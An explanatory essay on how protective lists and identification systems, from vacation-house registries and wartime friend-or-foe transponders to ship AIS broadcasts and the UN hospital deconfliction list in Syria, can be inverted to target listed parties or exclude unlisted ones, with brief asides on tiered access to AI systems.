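# How safety lists of protected or permitted people can be turned to targeting and exclusion

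## What a safety list does and how it can be turned around

A safety list is a record, mark or test that identifies people or things so that others will protect them or let them through. For example, air forces mark aircraft as friendly with transponders, which are radios that answer a coded challenge. Aid agencies give warring armies the coordinates of hospitals, and websites check visitors' ages. Technology companies now use similar checks to decide who may rent large amounts of computing power or use certain AI models.

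A safety list is a kind of allowlist, a record or test of who has protection or permission. Everyone else gets the default treatment. An allowlist is inverted when an attacker uses it to find the people on it, or when a gatekeeper uses it to turn away people whom nobody meant to exclude.

### Tags, registries, credentials and tiers

Safety lists differ mainly in where the identifying information is kept. A tag is a signal or mark that the protected party carries, such as a transponder's reply or an emblem painted on a roof. A registry is a central list of protected or permitted parties, run by a keeper. A credential is a signed statement about its holder, who can show it to others. In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) call the organisation that generates a credential the issuer and the one that reads it the verifier. In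 their example, a pharmacy issues a vaccination card and a concert venue checks it.

A tier is a level of service tied to a level of vetting. Tiers replace a yes-or-no answer with a graded one, but they still depend on a registry or a credential. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers of access to AI systems. Anyone could use deliberately limited learning tools anonymously. More capable research systems would require registration and identification, and the most capable models would be open only to vetted organisations, whose use the provider would log in full.

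### Four steps, and a list of empty houses

Each of these systems has to enrol people, store information about them, let somebody look it up, and decide what to do with the answer. The holiday watch that many American police departments offer, in which residents register their house before going away, includes all four steps. The South Elgin Police Department's *Vacation House Watch* keeps the details in databases that its officers and the dispatch centre can search, and officers then check on the house periodically for up to 30 days. The Deer Park Police Department in Texas asks residents to apply in person with photo identification, which makes it harder for a stranger to enrol somebody else's home. It also logs each inspection and gives the resident the log afterwards.

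Tags and credentials involve the same steps, but the steps happen in different places. A transponder stores its own code, and the query is a radio signal. A credential stays in its holder's pocket or phone until somebody asks to see it.

A register of empty houses is also useful to burglars. Newspapers keep a similar one, because subscribers who go on holiday ask them to pause delivery. In June 2012 police in Los Angeles County stopped a car and found stolen property and a "vacation hold" list of names, addresses and dates of absence. Prosecutors estimated the losses from dozens of burglaries at $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eight indicted in burglarizing of vacationing L.A. Times subscribers* (2013). CBS News' *Burglary ring targeted vacationing LA Times subscribers* reports that detectives believed a repairman who serviced machines for the paper's distributors had taken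 the lists from their warehouses. LAist pointed out that many of the victims had paused delivery so that nobody would notice they were away.

### The same test gives both answers

The burglars could use the newspaper's list unchanged, for a reason that applies generally. Let P(x) equal 1 if x is protected and 0 if x is not. Then 1 − P(x) equals 1 exactly when x is unprotected, so anyone who can identify the protected can also identify the unprotected. An air defence crew that can work out which aircraft to spare has, by the same calculation, worked out which ones it may shoot at. A hostile reader who is looking for the protected parties can use P directly.

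The test can't limit what people do with its answer, because they use it at the fourth step, after the test has given it. Making the test more accurate doesn't help, since accuracy helps an attacker as much as a protector. Limits have to come instead from restrictions on who may query and how often, from how much each answer contains, or from penalties for misuse.

Drug design offers a close parallel. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for cancer drugs, describes how one group changed a generative model to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. The model produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Nobody synthesised or tested any of them, so their actual toxicity is unconfirmed, but the episode is evidence of how easy the reversal was.

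The symmetry holds only if whoever asks gets an answer about every person. A registry that anyone can search meets this condition, but a credential may not. Although a valid card proves that its holder qualifies, a person who shows no card may be unqualified, may have left it at home, or may not want to show it. Gatekeepers often treat a missing card as proof that someone doesn't qualify, and so they shut out people who do.

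The best-known evidence on whether hostile readers use a list to find people who are not on it comes from handgun permits. In December 2008, a newspaper in Memphis, Tennessee, published a searchable database of people with permits to carry handguns. Gun-rights groups protested that it would lead criminals to gun owners' homes, as Acquisti and Tucker (2010) recorded in an early draft of their study of the episode. But in the final version, *Guns, Privacy, and Crime*, Acquisti and Tucker (2022) found that after the database became widely known, burglaries fell in zip codes with many permits and rose in zip codes with few. That is what one would expect if burglars were using the list to find people who were not on it.

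*Does the disclosure of gun ownership affect crime* (2019) examines two New York counties where officials' records of every handgun permit holder, with names and addresses, also became public suddenly. But it reports little evidence that this deterred crime against the permit holders or their neighbours, so the Memphis result is suggestive at most. The symmetry itself concerns the effort involved and doesn't depend on how burglars behave.

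### Two kinds of inversion

In a targeting inversion, a listed party is harmed because the list identifies or locates it, as happened to the holidaymakers in Los Angeles. In an exclusion inversion, a party loses protection or access because it is not on the list or cannot prove that it is. This would happen to a Deer Park resident whose house the police leave off their rounds because the resident has no photo identification. The two need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, stricter proof of identity keeps strangers off a list but gives its keeper more personal information that could leak.

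A safety list can be used for targeting in three main ways. The simplest is to query a list that anyone may query. WhatsApp lets users send it phone numbers to find out which of their contacts have accounts, and it has to answer for the service to work. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers and checked them at up to 7,000 a second from one university server, which they made no attempt to disguise. They identified about 3.5 billion accounts and collected encryption keys, timestamps and, where users shared them, profile pictures and short "about" texts. An earlier team, using the ordinary app, had needed 34 days to find 5 million accounts. Even without this extra data, knowing that a number has an account is sensitive in countries that ban WhatsApp. The 2025 study found active numbers in China, Myanmar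 and North Korea, where confirming that a known person has an account could have serious consequences for that person. The researchers worked with the company on a remedy and confirmed that it had added the missing limit on queries.

A second route is a leak from where the list is kept, as with the vacation lists. Encryption and locked doors help, but the Los Angeles lists leaked from a warehouse where workers needed them on paper. The International Business Times reported that burglars also used the vacation holds of the Contra Costa Times in northern California, and that an executive there said the company had changed its records so that the lists no longer showed who was on holiday. That is a better fix than a stronger lock, but leaving an address off a delivery list can also reveal that someone is away, because anyone with last week's copy can compare the two and find the empty house.

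The keeper of a list can also change its purpose without outside involvement. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) created Secure Flight in 2007 to counter terrorism by checking the details airline passengers provide against government watchlists. CP24's *ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from U.S. airport security* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on internal data from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. From the start of President Trump's current term through February 2026, the TSA gave ICE the records of more than 31,000 travellers, and ICE made more than 800 arrests after those tips. Reuters could not establish how many of the arrests took place inside airports, and had no figures from earlier years for comparison.

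The transfers took place under a formal agreement from May 2025, according to Government Executive's *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (2026). In the agreement, the TSA cites the 2008 Secure Flight rule, an aviation safety regulation, as its authority. In January 2026 the agency's acting head told a House committee that the TSA did not send the information to ICE but helped ICE check against it. Government Executive describes the agreement as contradicting testimony to Congress.

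### Function creep

Scholars call this kind of change function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper on what it meant. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. The change is transformative because it does more than expand the same activity, imperceptible because it looks like a small step while it is happening, and contestable because people who would have objected never got the chance. In an earlier abstract, Koops used this last point to distinguish function creep from innovation, since in function creep people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change needs discussion. Secure Flight fits the definition well. The TSA cited the old rule for the new use, and the public learned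 of the agreement only after a watchdog group had sued for the records.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, criticises definitions like this one for treating function creep as a technical accident and an exception. It argues that repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally work, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. If function creep is exceptional, a clear statement of purpose and some oversight may be enough to protect people on a list, but if it is normal, only information the keeper never collected is safe from reuse. The Secure Flight case supports the essay's view, at least where the keeper and the new user belong to the same government department, as the TSA and ICE do.

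### How people get shut out

Any list that brings a benefit attracts people who don't qualify, and exclusion often begins when the list's keepers respond by asking for stronger proof. Some refugee camps scan people's irises before giving them food or cash. Woodruff and colleagues report that supporters say scanning stops people from registering twice, while refugee advocates object that it builds a database of vulnerable people's permanent identifiers.

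Requiring stronger proof narrows the criteria in practice, even if the official rules about who qualifies stay the same, because it leads to false rejections of people who do qualify. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, used randomised and natural experiments to study the introduction of stricter biometric checks in India's largest social protection programme. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

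A list can also miss people because its categories are wrong from the start. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing human-like conversational AI, argues that keepers can always extend a list of vulnerable groups but never complete it. Someone who is not vulnerable in January may be by March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or a job loss, and the users most at risk in a conversation often match no entry. People who do match can face restrictions even when they are not at risk.

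The last way to turn a safety list around is to leave the list unchanged but treat everyone who isn't on it worse. Suppose a police department that is short of officers stops its ordinary patrols and checks only registered houses. Every unregistered house is then less safe than it was before the scheme began. Tiered access to AI carries the same risk if providers move ordinary capabilities out of the anonymous tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* itself warns against using worry about the most powerful systems to justify restricting those that pose little risk.

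### When listing helps

Security specialists have long disagreed about whether publishing sensitive information does more for attackers or for defenders. The legal scholar Peter Swire, in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), sorted cases by two variables: how much disclosure helps the attackers, and how much it improves the defence. The same comparison works for a safety list. Let c be the share of its readers who comply with it, and b the harm that each of them then avoids. Let m be the share of readers who are hostile, f the share of listed parties that those readers could not have found otherwise, and h the harm they add when they find one. Per reader, listing helps when

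c·b > m·f·h

For a list with c = 0.9, b = 1, m = 0.1, f = 0.5 and h = 20, the left side is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.0. The list does net harm even though nine in ten readers respect it. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the harm from a small hostile minority can outweigh the benefit from a large compliant majority when each attack is much worse than each mistake the list prevents.

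The result depends heavily on f. If f is 0.4, the right side falls to 0.8 and the same list does net good; the list breaks even at 0.45. People dispute this term more than any other, because it depends on what attackers would have known if the list had never existed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call such knowledge "counterfactual possession". They write about publishing AI research, but two of their points also apply to safety lists. First, attackers gain most when they can use the information but couldn't have found it themselves, so f may be near zero for an army with satellites and close to one for a militia without them. Second, they reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have published anyway, and argue that a publisher should ask which decision it would want the whole field to make.

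For the vacation lists, f was probably high but below one. Uncollected newspapers on a driveway also reveal an empty house, and pausing delivery removes that clue. But a burglar has to be on the right street to see the newspapers, whereas the stolen lists gave the thieves dates and led them to homes across two counties. The thieves still watched each house before breaking in, so they didn't fully trust the list.

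The inequality includes only the harm from targeting. The losses of people whom a list shuts out would also have to go on the right-hand side. A keeper who leaves out these losses will wrongly judge some lists worth having.

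## Friend-or-foe tags on aircraft and ships

In September 1939, three days after Britain declared war on Germany, British Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes they had mistaken for German aircraft. Radar could detect approaching aircraft, but they all looked alike on the screen, and most flew too high and too fast for anyone on the ground to recognise. Air forces therefore fitted their aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders.

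### From the challenge to the decision to fire

An IFF check starts when an interrogator, a transmitter that usually works alongside a radar, sends a short pattern of pulses on an agreed frequency. A transponder that receives the right pattern sends back a coded reply after a fixed delay. Most later systems reply on a second frequency so that one aircraft's reply doesn't trigger another's transponder. In the Mark X system, which the United States introduced in the early 1950s, the reply used up to twelve pulses to represent four digits. Depending on the pattern sent, the digits gave the aircraft's type or mission, or its individual number.

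The reply also gives the aircraft's position. The antenna picks up signals best from the direction it faces, which supplies the bearing, and the delay supplies the range:

range = c × (t − d) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, t is the time between challenge and reply, and d is the transponder's fixed delay. If the reply arrives after 403 microseconds and the delay is 3 microseconds, the signals traveled for 400 microseconds and covered 120 km there and back, so the aircraft is 60 km away.

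An operator then matches the reply to a blip on the radar screen, and this match can be wrong. *General IFF Principles*, part of a US Navy radar manual, lists wide beams as a cause of faulty identification, because two aircraft close together can fall inside the same beam. It also warns that stray side beams can make one friendly craft seem to reply from every direction.

A correct reply means that the crew should hold fire. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the transponder may have failed, the pilot may have switched it off, or the aircraft may be a civilian one that never carried IFF equipment. IFF can therefore identify friends but not enemies. A crew needs other evidence, such as the aircraft's course or appearance, before calling it hostile, but may not have time to collect any if it thinks it is under attack.

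### A reply to anyone who asks

Early transponders couldn't distinguish a friendly interrogator from a hostile one. They replied to any transmitter that sent the right pulses, so an enemy could calculate the bearing and range of the aircraft or ship the same way a friendly operator did.

The transponder's reply is also much easier to detect than the aircraft's radar echo. A radar pulse weakens on the way out and its echo weakens again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. The reply starts at full power from the aircraft, so its strength falls only with the square. Doubling the distance cuts an echo to a sixteenth of its strength but a reply only to a quarter. When replies use their own frequency, reflections from hills and waves don't hide them either. A pilot who flies low to avoid radar loses most of that protection if the transponder is on.

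### Perfectos and the German night fighters

The German FuG 25a, which entered service in 1941, let a radar operator on the ground identify an aircraft as friendly but gave the pilot no way to verify the operator's identity. The system looked secure because its code changed every day. Ground crews set the code before take-off by pushing two keys into the unit, and the operator listened for the right pattern through headphones.

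British engineers studied captured sets, including one from a German pilot who crashed while showing off with aerobatics near the English coast. In early 1944 they first used what they had learned, against the few German pathfinder aircraft that were leading bombers to England and dropping flares for them. The pathfinders had their transponders on because German ground stations used the replies to guide them. The British modified their ground radars to trigger the same replies, which made the pathfinders stand out from every other aircraft on the screen. They then directed Mosquito fighters to them. Early attempts achieved little, but with practice the Mosquitoes shot down about half the pathfinders.

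That summer the Royal Air Force began fitting Mosquitoes with a set called Perfectos, which did the same job over Germany. It imitated the pulses of a German radar, and any FuG 25a nearby replied. The crew compared the strength of the reply at different antennas to find its direction, and timed the reply to find the range. An older device, Serrate, homed on the night fighters' radar but gave no range, so a crew using it needed its own radar for the final approach.

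As German losses rose in late 1944, the Germans soon suspected that the transponder was to blame. Commanders told pilots to leave it off until they neared their bases, then switch it on so that German anti-aircraft gunners wouldn't fire at them. Tired crews forgot, and the gunners shot some of them down. As these incidents mounted, gunners became reluctant to fire, which helped any real attackers.

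It's unclear how much of the rise in losses Perfectos caused. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, wrote that the Mosquitoes, which homed on both radar and IFF, never shot down large numbers of night fighters but did confuse the German defences. If so, much of the damage came from the German response. The gunners had also distrusted the FuG 25a before Perfectos appeared, because it was complicated and often didn't work. Price also records a suspicion in 1944 that Japanese fighters were finding American B-29 bombers by their IFF.

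### QRC-248 and Combat Tree in Vietnam

North Vietnamese ground controllers directed their MiG fighters almost minute by minute, and used the aircraft's Soviet-made transponders to keep track of them. The US Air Force could read those transponders with a set called the QRC-248, which it installed in the EC-121, a converted airliner full of radar equipment. *College Eye* (1968), the Air Force's official report on the unit that flew these aircraft, dates the set's operational use from 21 July 1967. At first the crews could only listen for replies that North Vietnamese radars had triggered. In October they got permission to trigger replies themselves.

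The QRC-248 helped most over land. The EC-121's radar worked best when its beam bounced off the sea, so crews had been circling over the Gulf of Tonkin at 50 to 300 feet, in severe heat. Even then, over land they detected only aircraft at about 10,000 feet or above. By December 1967 the unit had abandoned the low orbit and relied almost entirely on the QRC-248. Accounts of the war put its range at about 175 nautical miles against a low-flying MiG, whereas the radar could have trouble detecting one at 100 miles even at medium altitude.

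An Air Force analysis of October to mid-December 1967 found that crews had reported only about 25% of the MiGs that flew while they were on station, and between 30% and 60% of those that used IFF. According to *College Eye*, these figures were incomplete because crews reported only the MiGs that somebody acted on. Crews also had to follow restrictions on interrogation approved by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence.

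Detecting an enemy transponder helped only if somebody acted on the warning. On 23 August 1967 an EC-121 picked up the transponders of two MiG-21s that were flying low to avoid the American fighters' radar, and its crew reported their position. The American escort didn't react. The MiGs climbed above the clouds, dived on the strike force and destroyed two F-4 fighters.

A single more advanced aircraft, Rivet Top, also arrived in 1967. It could interrogate the Soviet-made transponders, according to HistoryNet, and it also intercepted North Vietnamese radio messages. *Making a MiG-Killer* (Hankins, 2019) reports that American forces claimed 20 MiG kills while Rivet Top was briefly in use, and that it contributed directly to 13 of those claims. These totals don't show how many of the 13 depended on the transponders and how many on the radio messages.

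Combat Tree, which arrived around the end of 1971, put an interrogator in the F-4 itself. Hankins (2013), in *The Phantom Menace*, says its main attraction was that pilots could identify a distant radar contact without flying close enough to see it, so in theory they could use the full 13-mile range of their Sparrow missiles. Crews reportedly picked up MiGs at 50 to 60 nautical miles. On 10 May 1972, F-4s shot down two MiGs from beyond visual range after identifying them with Combat Tree. But the rules of engagement still prohibited some long-range shots, and Hankins considers early warning the system's real value. Combat Tree also misidentified at least one F-4 as a MiG, but a crew using a telescopic camera recognised the aircraft before anyone fired.

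Combat Tree also did not win the air battle on its own. In June and July 1972, when it was already in service, Air Force F-4s shot down 8 MiGs and the Air Force lost 13 F-4s. Between August and October, they shot down 21 MiGs and the Air Force lost 6 F-4s. Hankins attributes much of that change to Teaball, a ground centre that combined radar with intercepted North Vietnamese radio traffic and warned pilots directly, so the 21 shootdowns cannot simply be attributed to the MiGs' transponders.

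North Vietnamese pilots began switching their transponders off or using them only briefly, for example at a turning point. American crews had probably helped give the secret away by reporting MiGs over the radio at distances beyond the range of any fighter's radar, while the North Vietnamese listened. The risk of exposure was probably one reason for the limits on interrogation, since the trick loses its value once the other side notices it.

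Hankins explains that switching off their friend-or-foe tags separated pilots from the ground controllers, on whom they depended heavily and who had been their chief advantage. If the pilots also kept radio silence, their own side's surface-to-air missiles might shoot them down, and if they called the missile sites to prevent that, Teaball's operators could locate them.

### The cost of staying silent

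German and North Vietnamese pilots both risked letting the enemy use their transponder signals to target them, but if they turned the transponders off, their own side could mistake them for the enemy.

A pilot who switches off the transponder to avoid being followed also affects other friendly aircraft, because silence becomes a weaker sign of an enemy. Suppose 100 aircraft approach a defended area, 80 of them friendly and 20 hostile, and the hostile ones never send a valid reply. If one friendly transponder in twenty fails, 4 friendly aircraft are silent along with the 20 hostile ones, so one silent aircraft in six is friendly. If half the friendly crews also switch off their transponders, and one in twenty of the remaining sets fails, 42 friendly aircraft are silent. A gunner who fires at every silent aircraft would then be firing at friendly ones about two-thirds of the time.

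Commanders can tell gunners to hold fire until they are sure a target is hostile, but that gives real attackers more time. The policy with the fewest friendly-fire deaths may therefore not save the most lives.

### Making the questioner prove itself

The better remedy is to restrict who can trigger the transponder. The American Mark XII system does this with Mode 4, in which the interrogator adds an encrypted message to its challenge. The transponder checks the message with a matching secret key, which changes daily, and does not reply if the check fails. An enemy who knows the right frequency and pulse pattern but not the key gets no reply, so neither Perfectos nor the QRC-248 could have triggered a Mode 4 transponder.

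Mode 4 also makes an overheard reply less useful, because the wait before the reply changes with each challenge in a way that only someone with the key can predict. The friendly interrogator subtracts the correct wait and gets the true range. An eavesdropper who calculates the range from the reply's timing gets an answer that jumps from one pulse to the next.

But an enemy could record a genuine challenge and send it again. Mode 5, which most NATO members began to install around 2016, counters this by tying the encryption to the time, so that an old challenge soon stops working. It also spreads the signal over a wider band to make it harder to detect. Mode 5 includes a last-chance challenge, sent just before firing, that a transponder answers even on standby. A crew can therefore stay quiet for most of a flight and still identify itself to a friend who is about to shoot.

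The changeover has been slow. A joint American test in 2014 found deficiencies that needed further work, and forces have kept Mode 4 running longer than planned so that aircraft without the new equipment can still identify themselves.

### Lost keys, faulty sets and civilian aircraft

Encryption moves much of the risk to the keys. An enemy who captures a working set with its key can challenge friendly aircraft and pose as one. Designers in the Second World War tried to prevent capture by wiring explosive charges into IFF sets. The destruct switch was next to the power switch, and so many pilots blew up their sets by accident that engineers eventually secured it with a thin wire. Changing keys daily limits the damage from a capture, but any friendly aircraft that misses the new key won't be identified as friendly.

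Friendly forces have killed people who were on the list because of wrong codes and faulty IFF sets. In April 1994 two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were using the wrong code for the area, the encrypted check didn't produce a steady reply, and the F-15 pilots then mistook them by eye for Soviet-built Hinds. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without the crew knowing.

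A directional antenna can find the bearing of an encrypted signal even if its operator can't read the message. Price describes how the American submarine *Batfish* sank three Japanese submarines on successive nights by homing on their radar. An interrogator reveals its position in the same way whenever it sends a challenge. Designers of digital emblems for protected sites try to avoid this problem by letting armed forces check an emblem without revealing themselves.

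Civil aircraft can't join the encrypted system, because militaries would have to give secret keys to airlines worldwide. They carry an open transponder, developed from Mark X, that replies to any controller who asks. Its code can identify the flight, but anyone can imitate that code, so it can't prove that an aircraft is harmless. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, although the airliner's civil transponder was working. The crew had linked the airliner with a military reply that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left.

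### Tracking broadcasts in the Red Sea

To prevent collisions, the Automatic Identification System (AIS) on large merchant ships broadcasts each ship's name, position, course and speed every few seconds, without first receiving a challenge. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the signal, and websites republish the data. International rules require most large ships to keep AIS on, but a captain may switch it off if it puts the ship in danger.

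In late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea that it linked to Israel, and it later added American and British ships to its targets. Some crews addressed the attackers through the AIS destination field, where they can type anything. They wrote that everyone on board was Chinese, that the ship had no connection with Israel, or that it carried armed guards.

These messages were weak protection because a ship with Israeli links could type the same words. The Houthis could look up a ship's owner instead, but ownership records go out of date. In March 2024 Houthi missiles hit the *Huang Pu*, a Chinese-owned tanker, even though the group had said it would spare Chinese ships. The tanker had recently changed its name and operator, which may explain the mistake.

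Other captains switched AIS off. This hid the ship from anyone who was only watching a website, but merchant ships are slow and the shipping lanes are well known. A ship heading for the strait at 14 knots will travel no more than 28 nautical miles in the two hours after it switches AIS off, and a drone, a coastal radar or a lookout in a small boat can still find it. Shipping organisations warned during the attacks that switching AIS off was unlikely to stop a determined attacker and could make it harder for warships to help. It also increased the risk of collisions, which AIS was meant to prevent.

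## Lists and emblems that mark protected sites

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids attacks on hospitals. To show armies where a hospital is, its staff can display an emblem, such as a red cross painted on the roof. They can also put it on a deconfliction list, which gives the warring parties the coordinates of humanitarian sites so that they won't strike them. Once an army has the coordinates, the staff can't take them back, and the hospital can't move. Attacking a hospital that is neither marked nor listed is just as illegal.

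### The United Nations list in Syria

The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) started a deconfliction list for Syria in 2014, three years into the civil war. According to the summary of a later UN inquiry, reprinted in Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, aid organisations chose which sites to submit and vouched for the coordinates. OCHA forwarded these unchecked to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition. It sent nothing directly to the Syrian government, because Russia was supposed to pass the information on, and nothing to armed opposition groups.

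Recipients of the list took on no new duty. OCHA held that the list helped them obey the law that already bound them. The New York Times' *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, a late 2019 investigation, describes an understanding that recipients would not target the listed sites. But an OCHA document warned aid groups that joining "does not guarantee" safety, and recipients didn't have to confirm receiving the coordinates.

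Joining the list was officially voluntary, but according to Munzer al-Khalil, who headed the health directorate in Idlib, the last opposition-held province, many donors refused to support hospitals that stayed off it. This is an exclusion inversion, because a hospital could lose funding for refusing to reveal its location.

### What happened to the listed sites

OCHA didn't publish the list, so outsiders had to reconstruct it. The New York Times used data from five relief groups and public statements from others to identify 182 no-strike sites. It found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them (about 15%) since April 2019, all of them hospitals or clinics. The 182 sites came from groups that were willing to share their data or had already spoken publicly, so they aren't a random sample.

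The Syrian Network for Human Rights' *The United Nations Should Reveal the Medical Facilities That Have Been Targeted* counts 17 attacks on nine listed medical facilities between September 2014 and 12 July 2019. Nine of the 17 happened in the last eleven weeks of that period, during a government offensive in the northwest.

Human Rights Watch (2019) reported a much larger figure from Physicians for Human Rights, an advocacy group that documents attacks on health workers. The group told the UN Security Council that 578 attacks had hit at least 350 medical facilities between March 2011 and July 2019, and that at least 890 medical personnel had died. These numbers show how dangerous it was to run a hospital in Syria, but because they cover facilities both on and off the list, they don't show whether listing increased the danger.

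In August 2019, after ten members of the Security Council had asked for an investigation, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Board of Inquiry. He gave it seven incidents to examine. It dropped one, at a hospital that was neither on the list nor supported by the UN. For five of the other six, according to UN News (2020), the Board thought the Syrian government or its allies were likely responsible. Four of the cases show who had received the coordinates beforehand:

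| Site | OCHA sent coordinates to | Attack | Board's wording on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre | Russia, January 2019 | 3 May 2019 | "Highly probable": Syrian government |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre | Russia, March 2018 | 7 May 2019 | "Plausible": government and its allies |
| Nayrab refugee camp | Coalition and Turkey, April 2018 | 14 May 2019 | "Probable": armed opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham |
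| Ariha child protection centre | Russia, September 2018 | 28 July 2019 | "Highly probable": government and/or its allies |

The worst of these attacks, on Nayrab, killed 11 people, five of them children. One of the suspected attackers was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist armed group then strong in the northwest.

The Board could not visit any of the sites because the Syrian government didn't answer its requests. It made no legal findings, and it stressed that its evidence was too thin to attribute attacks conclusively, even where it wrote "highly probable". It never named Russia as responsible. In *How a UN Board of Inquiry Failed to Address the Real Problem*, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2020) objected that the Board examined one strike on the Kafr Nobol hospital but not two others, which the Centre attributes to Russian aircraft. The Centre also wrote that the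 Board found government responsibility "highly probable" in five attacks, which is stronger than the Board's own wording on Kafr Nabutha.

### Whether the list guided the attacks

Al-Khalil believed that sharing coordinates had helped the attackers. He told The New York Times that the bombing became more frequent, precise and destructive after his hospitals shared theirs. Hamza al-Khatib, the doctor who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo in 2016, refused a UN representative's request to share its location and said it survived because of this. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* recounts his refusal and argues that the UN had in effect handed out targeting information. Doctors Without Borders and many other groups stopped sharing coordinates. The UN's humanitarian chief asked Russia what it did with them, but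 had received no answer by late July 2019.

None of this proves that the attackers used the list. Al-Khatib's hospital is a single case, and a doctor whose unlisted hospital was destroyed could not have given a similar account. Attackers also had other ways to find hospitals. The Syrian Network for Human Rights reports that informers and reconnaissance aircraft found hospitals even after medical workers had moved them into basements and caves. It also reports that aid organisations shared the locations of only 20% to 50% of their facilities, and picked those that were already easy to find. The Network still opposed sharing because it expected Russia to exploit any coordinates it received, but it could not say with certainty that sharing had helped the attackers.

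A simple comparison of attack rates is misleading when the listed hospitals were already more likely to be attacked. Suppose a region has 40 conspicuous hospitals, each with a 25% chance of being bombed in a year, and 60 hidden ones, each with a 5% chance. If aid groups list only the conspicuous ones, bombs will hit about 10 of the 40 listed hospitals and 3 of the 60 unlisted ones. The listed hospitals are bombed at five times the rate of the unlisted ones, even if no pilot sees the list.

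Mistakes in the list give better evidence of whether attackers used it. The New York Times found that when a hospital was bombed in May 2019, its listed coordinates pointed to an unrelated structure about 765 metres to the north. A pilot aiming at those coordinates would have missed the hospital, so the attackers probably got its location from another source. The organisation that had submitted the coordinates then discovered that it had given wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites.

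The dates in the Board's cases are less helpful. The attacks on Rakaya, Ariha and Kafr Nabutha came roughly four, ten and fourteen months after OCHA's emails to Russia, and all three came after the government's offensive began in late April 2019. If Syrian commanders were using the list to find hospitals, they might have struck sooner, but they could also have kept the coordinates until they had a reason to attack the area. The list is very unlikely to have guided the attack at Nayrab, because the Board received no indication that the armed groups it suspected had ever seen the coordinates.

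A better study would compare hospitals in the same district that were similar in size, visibility and distance from the front. Because organisations joined at different times, researchers could check whether attacks on a hospital rose after OCHA sent out its coordinates, relative to attacks in the same months on similar hospitals not yet listed. Some coordinates were wrong, so researchers could also test whether bombs fell unusually often on listed points where no hospital stood. The figures described here from the New York Times, the Syrian Network for Human Rights, Physicians for Human Rights and the Board include neither comparison. Both would need OCHA's records of what it sent, to whom and when. The Network wanted OCHA to publish a complete database of listed facilities, which would help researchers but also give the locations to everyone else.

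### Why hospitals might still join

The inequality for when listing helps gives different results for different recipients of the same list. The Syrian Network for Human Rights recorded no coalition attacks on listed medical facilities, so the coalition may have used the list as intended, to avoid them. If Russian and Syrian forces ignored the protection the list was meant to give, sharing it with them prevented no harm, and it did net harm if it led them to even a few hospitals they could not otherwise have found.

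It would therefore make sense for a hospital to choose who receives its coordinates, which OCHA has allowed on request since September 2019. The Board instead recommended that OCHA notify every party directly, including the Syrian government and relevant opposition groups, unless an organisation objected for security reasons. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre thought this made the problem worse. In July 2019 the government had written to the UN that terrorists had overrun every health facility in Idlib and that none still counted as a hospital under the law, which suggested that it would not treat listed hospitals there as protected. The Board found no support for the government's claim at Rakaya, where staff were treating patients when the attack happened.

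Relief groups also joined because an army that has received a hospital's coordinates can't later say it didn't know where the hospital was. Group leaders told The New York Times that this was their only remaining hope, with war crimes trials perhaps decades away. A prosecutor can use the record only if it is accurate and shows that the army received the coordinates. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that his country had found 12 false coordinates in July 2019 alone, some of them off by up to 10 kilometres. Some of his claims proved false, but at least three relief groups had submitted wrong locations, which gave Russia an excuse.

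OCHA's revised procedure addresses both weaknesses. OCHA maps the coordinates, sends the map back to the organisation for confirmation, gives the notice a reference number and asks each recipient to acknowledge it. The Board also suggested renaming the scheme the "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism" to highlight its distinct nature within humanitarian law. It had found that some aid organisations mistakenly thought the scheme replaced that law.

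The record deters attacks only if somebody acts on it. When the UN representative asked al-Khatib for his coordinates, al-Khatib wanted an assurance that the UN would publicly blame Russia if the hospital was bombed, but the representative wouldn't give one. Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, argued that deconfliction can work if a "very loud, very noisy" investigation follows every strike. But Russia had cast 14 vetoes on Syria in the Security Council by the end of 2019. UN Geneva's *Senior panel probing violations in Syria, examining new measures to safeguard humanitarians* (2021) reports that Guterres put Egeland in charge of a panel in January 2021 to advise on strengthening the scheme.

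### Notices that never reach the person firing

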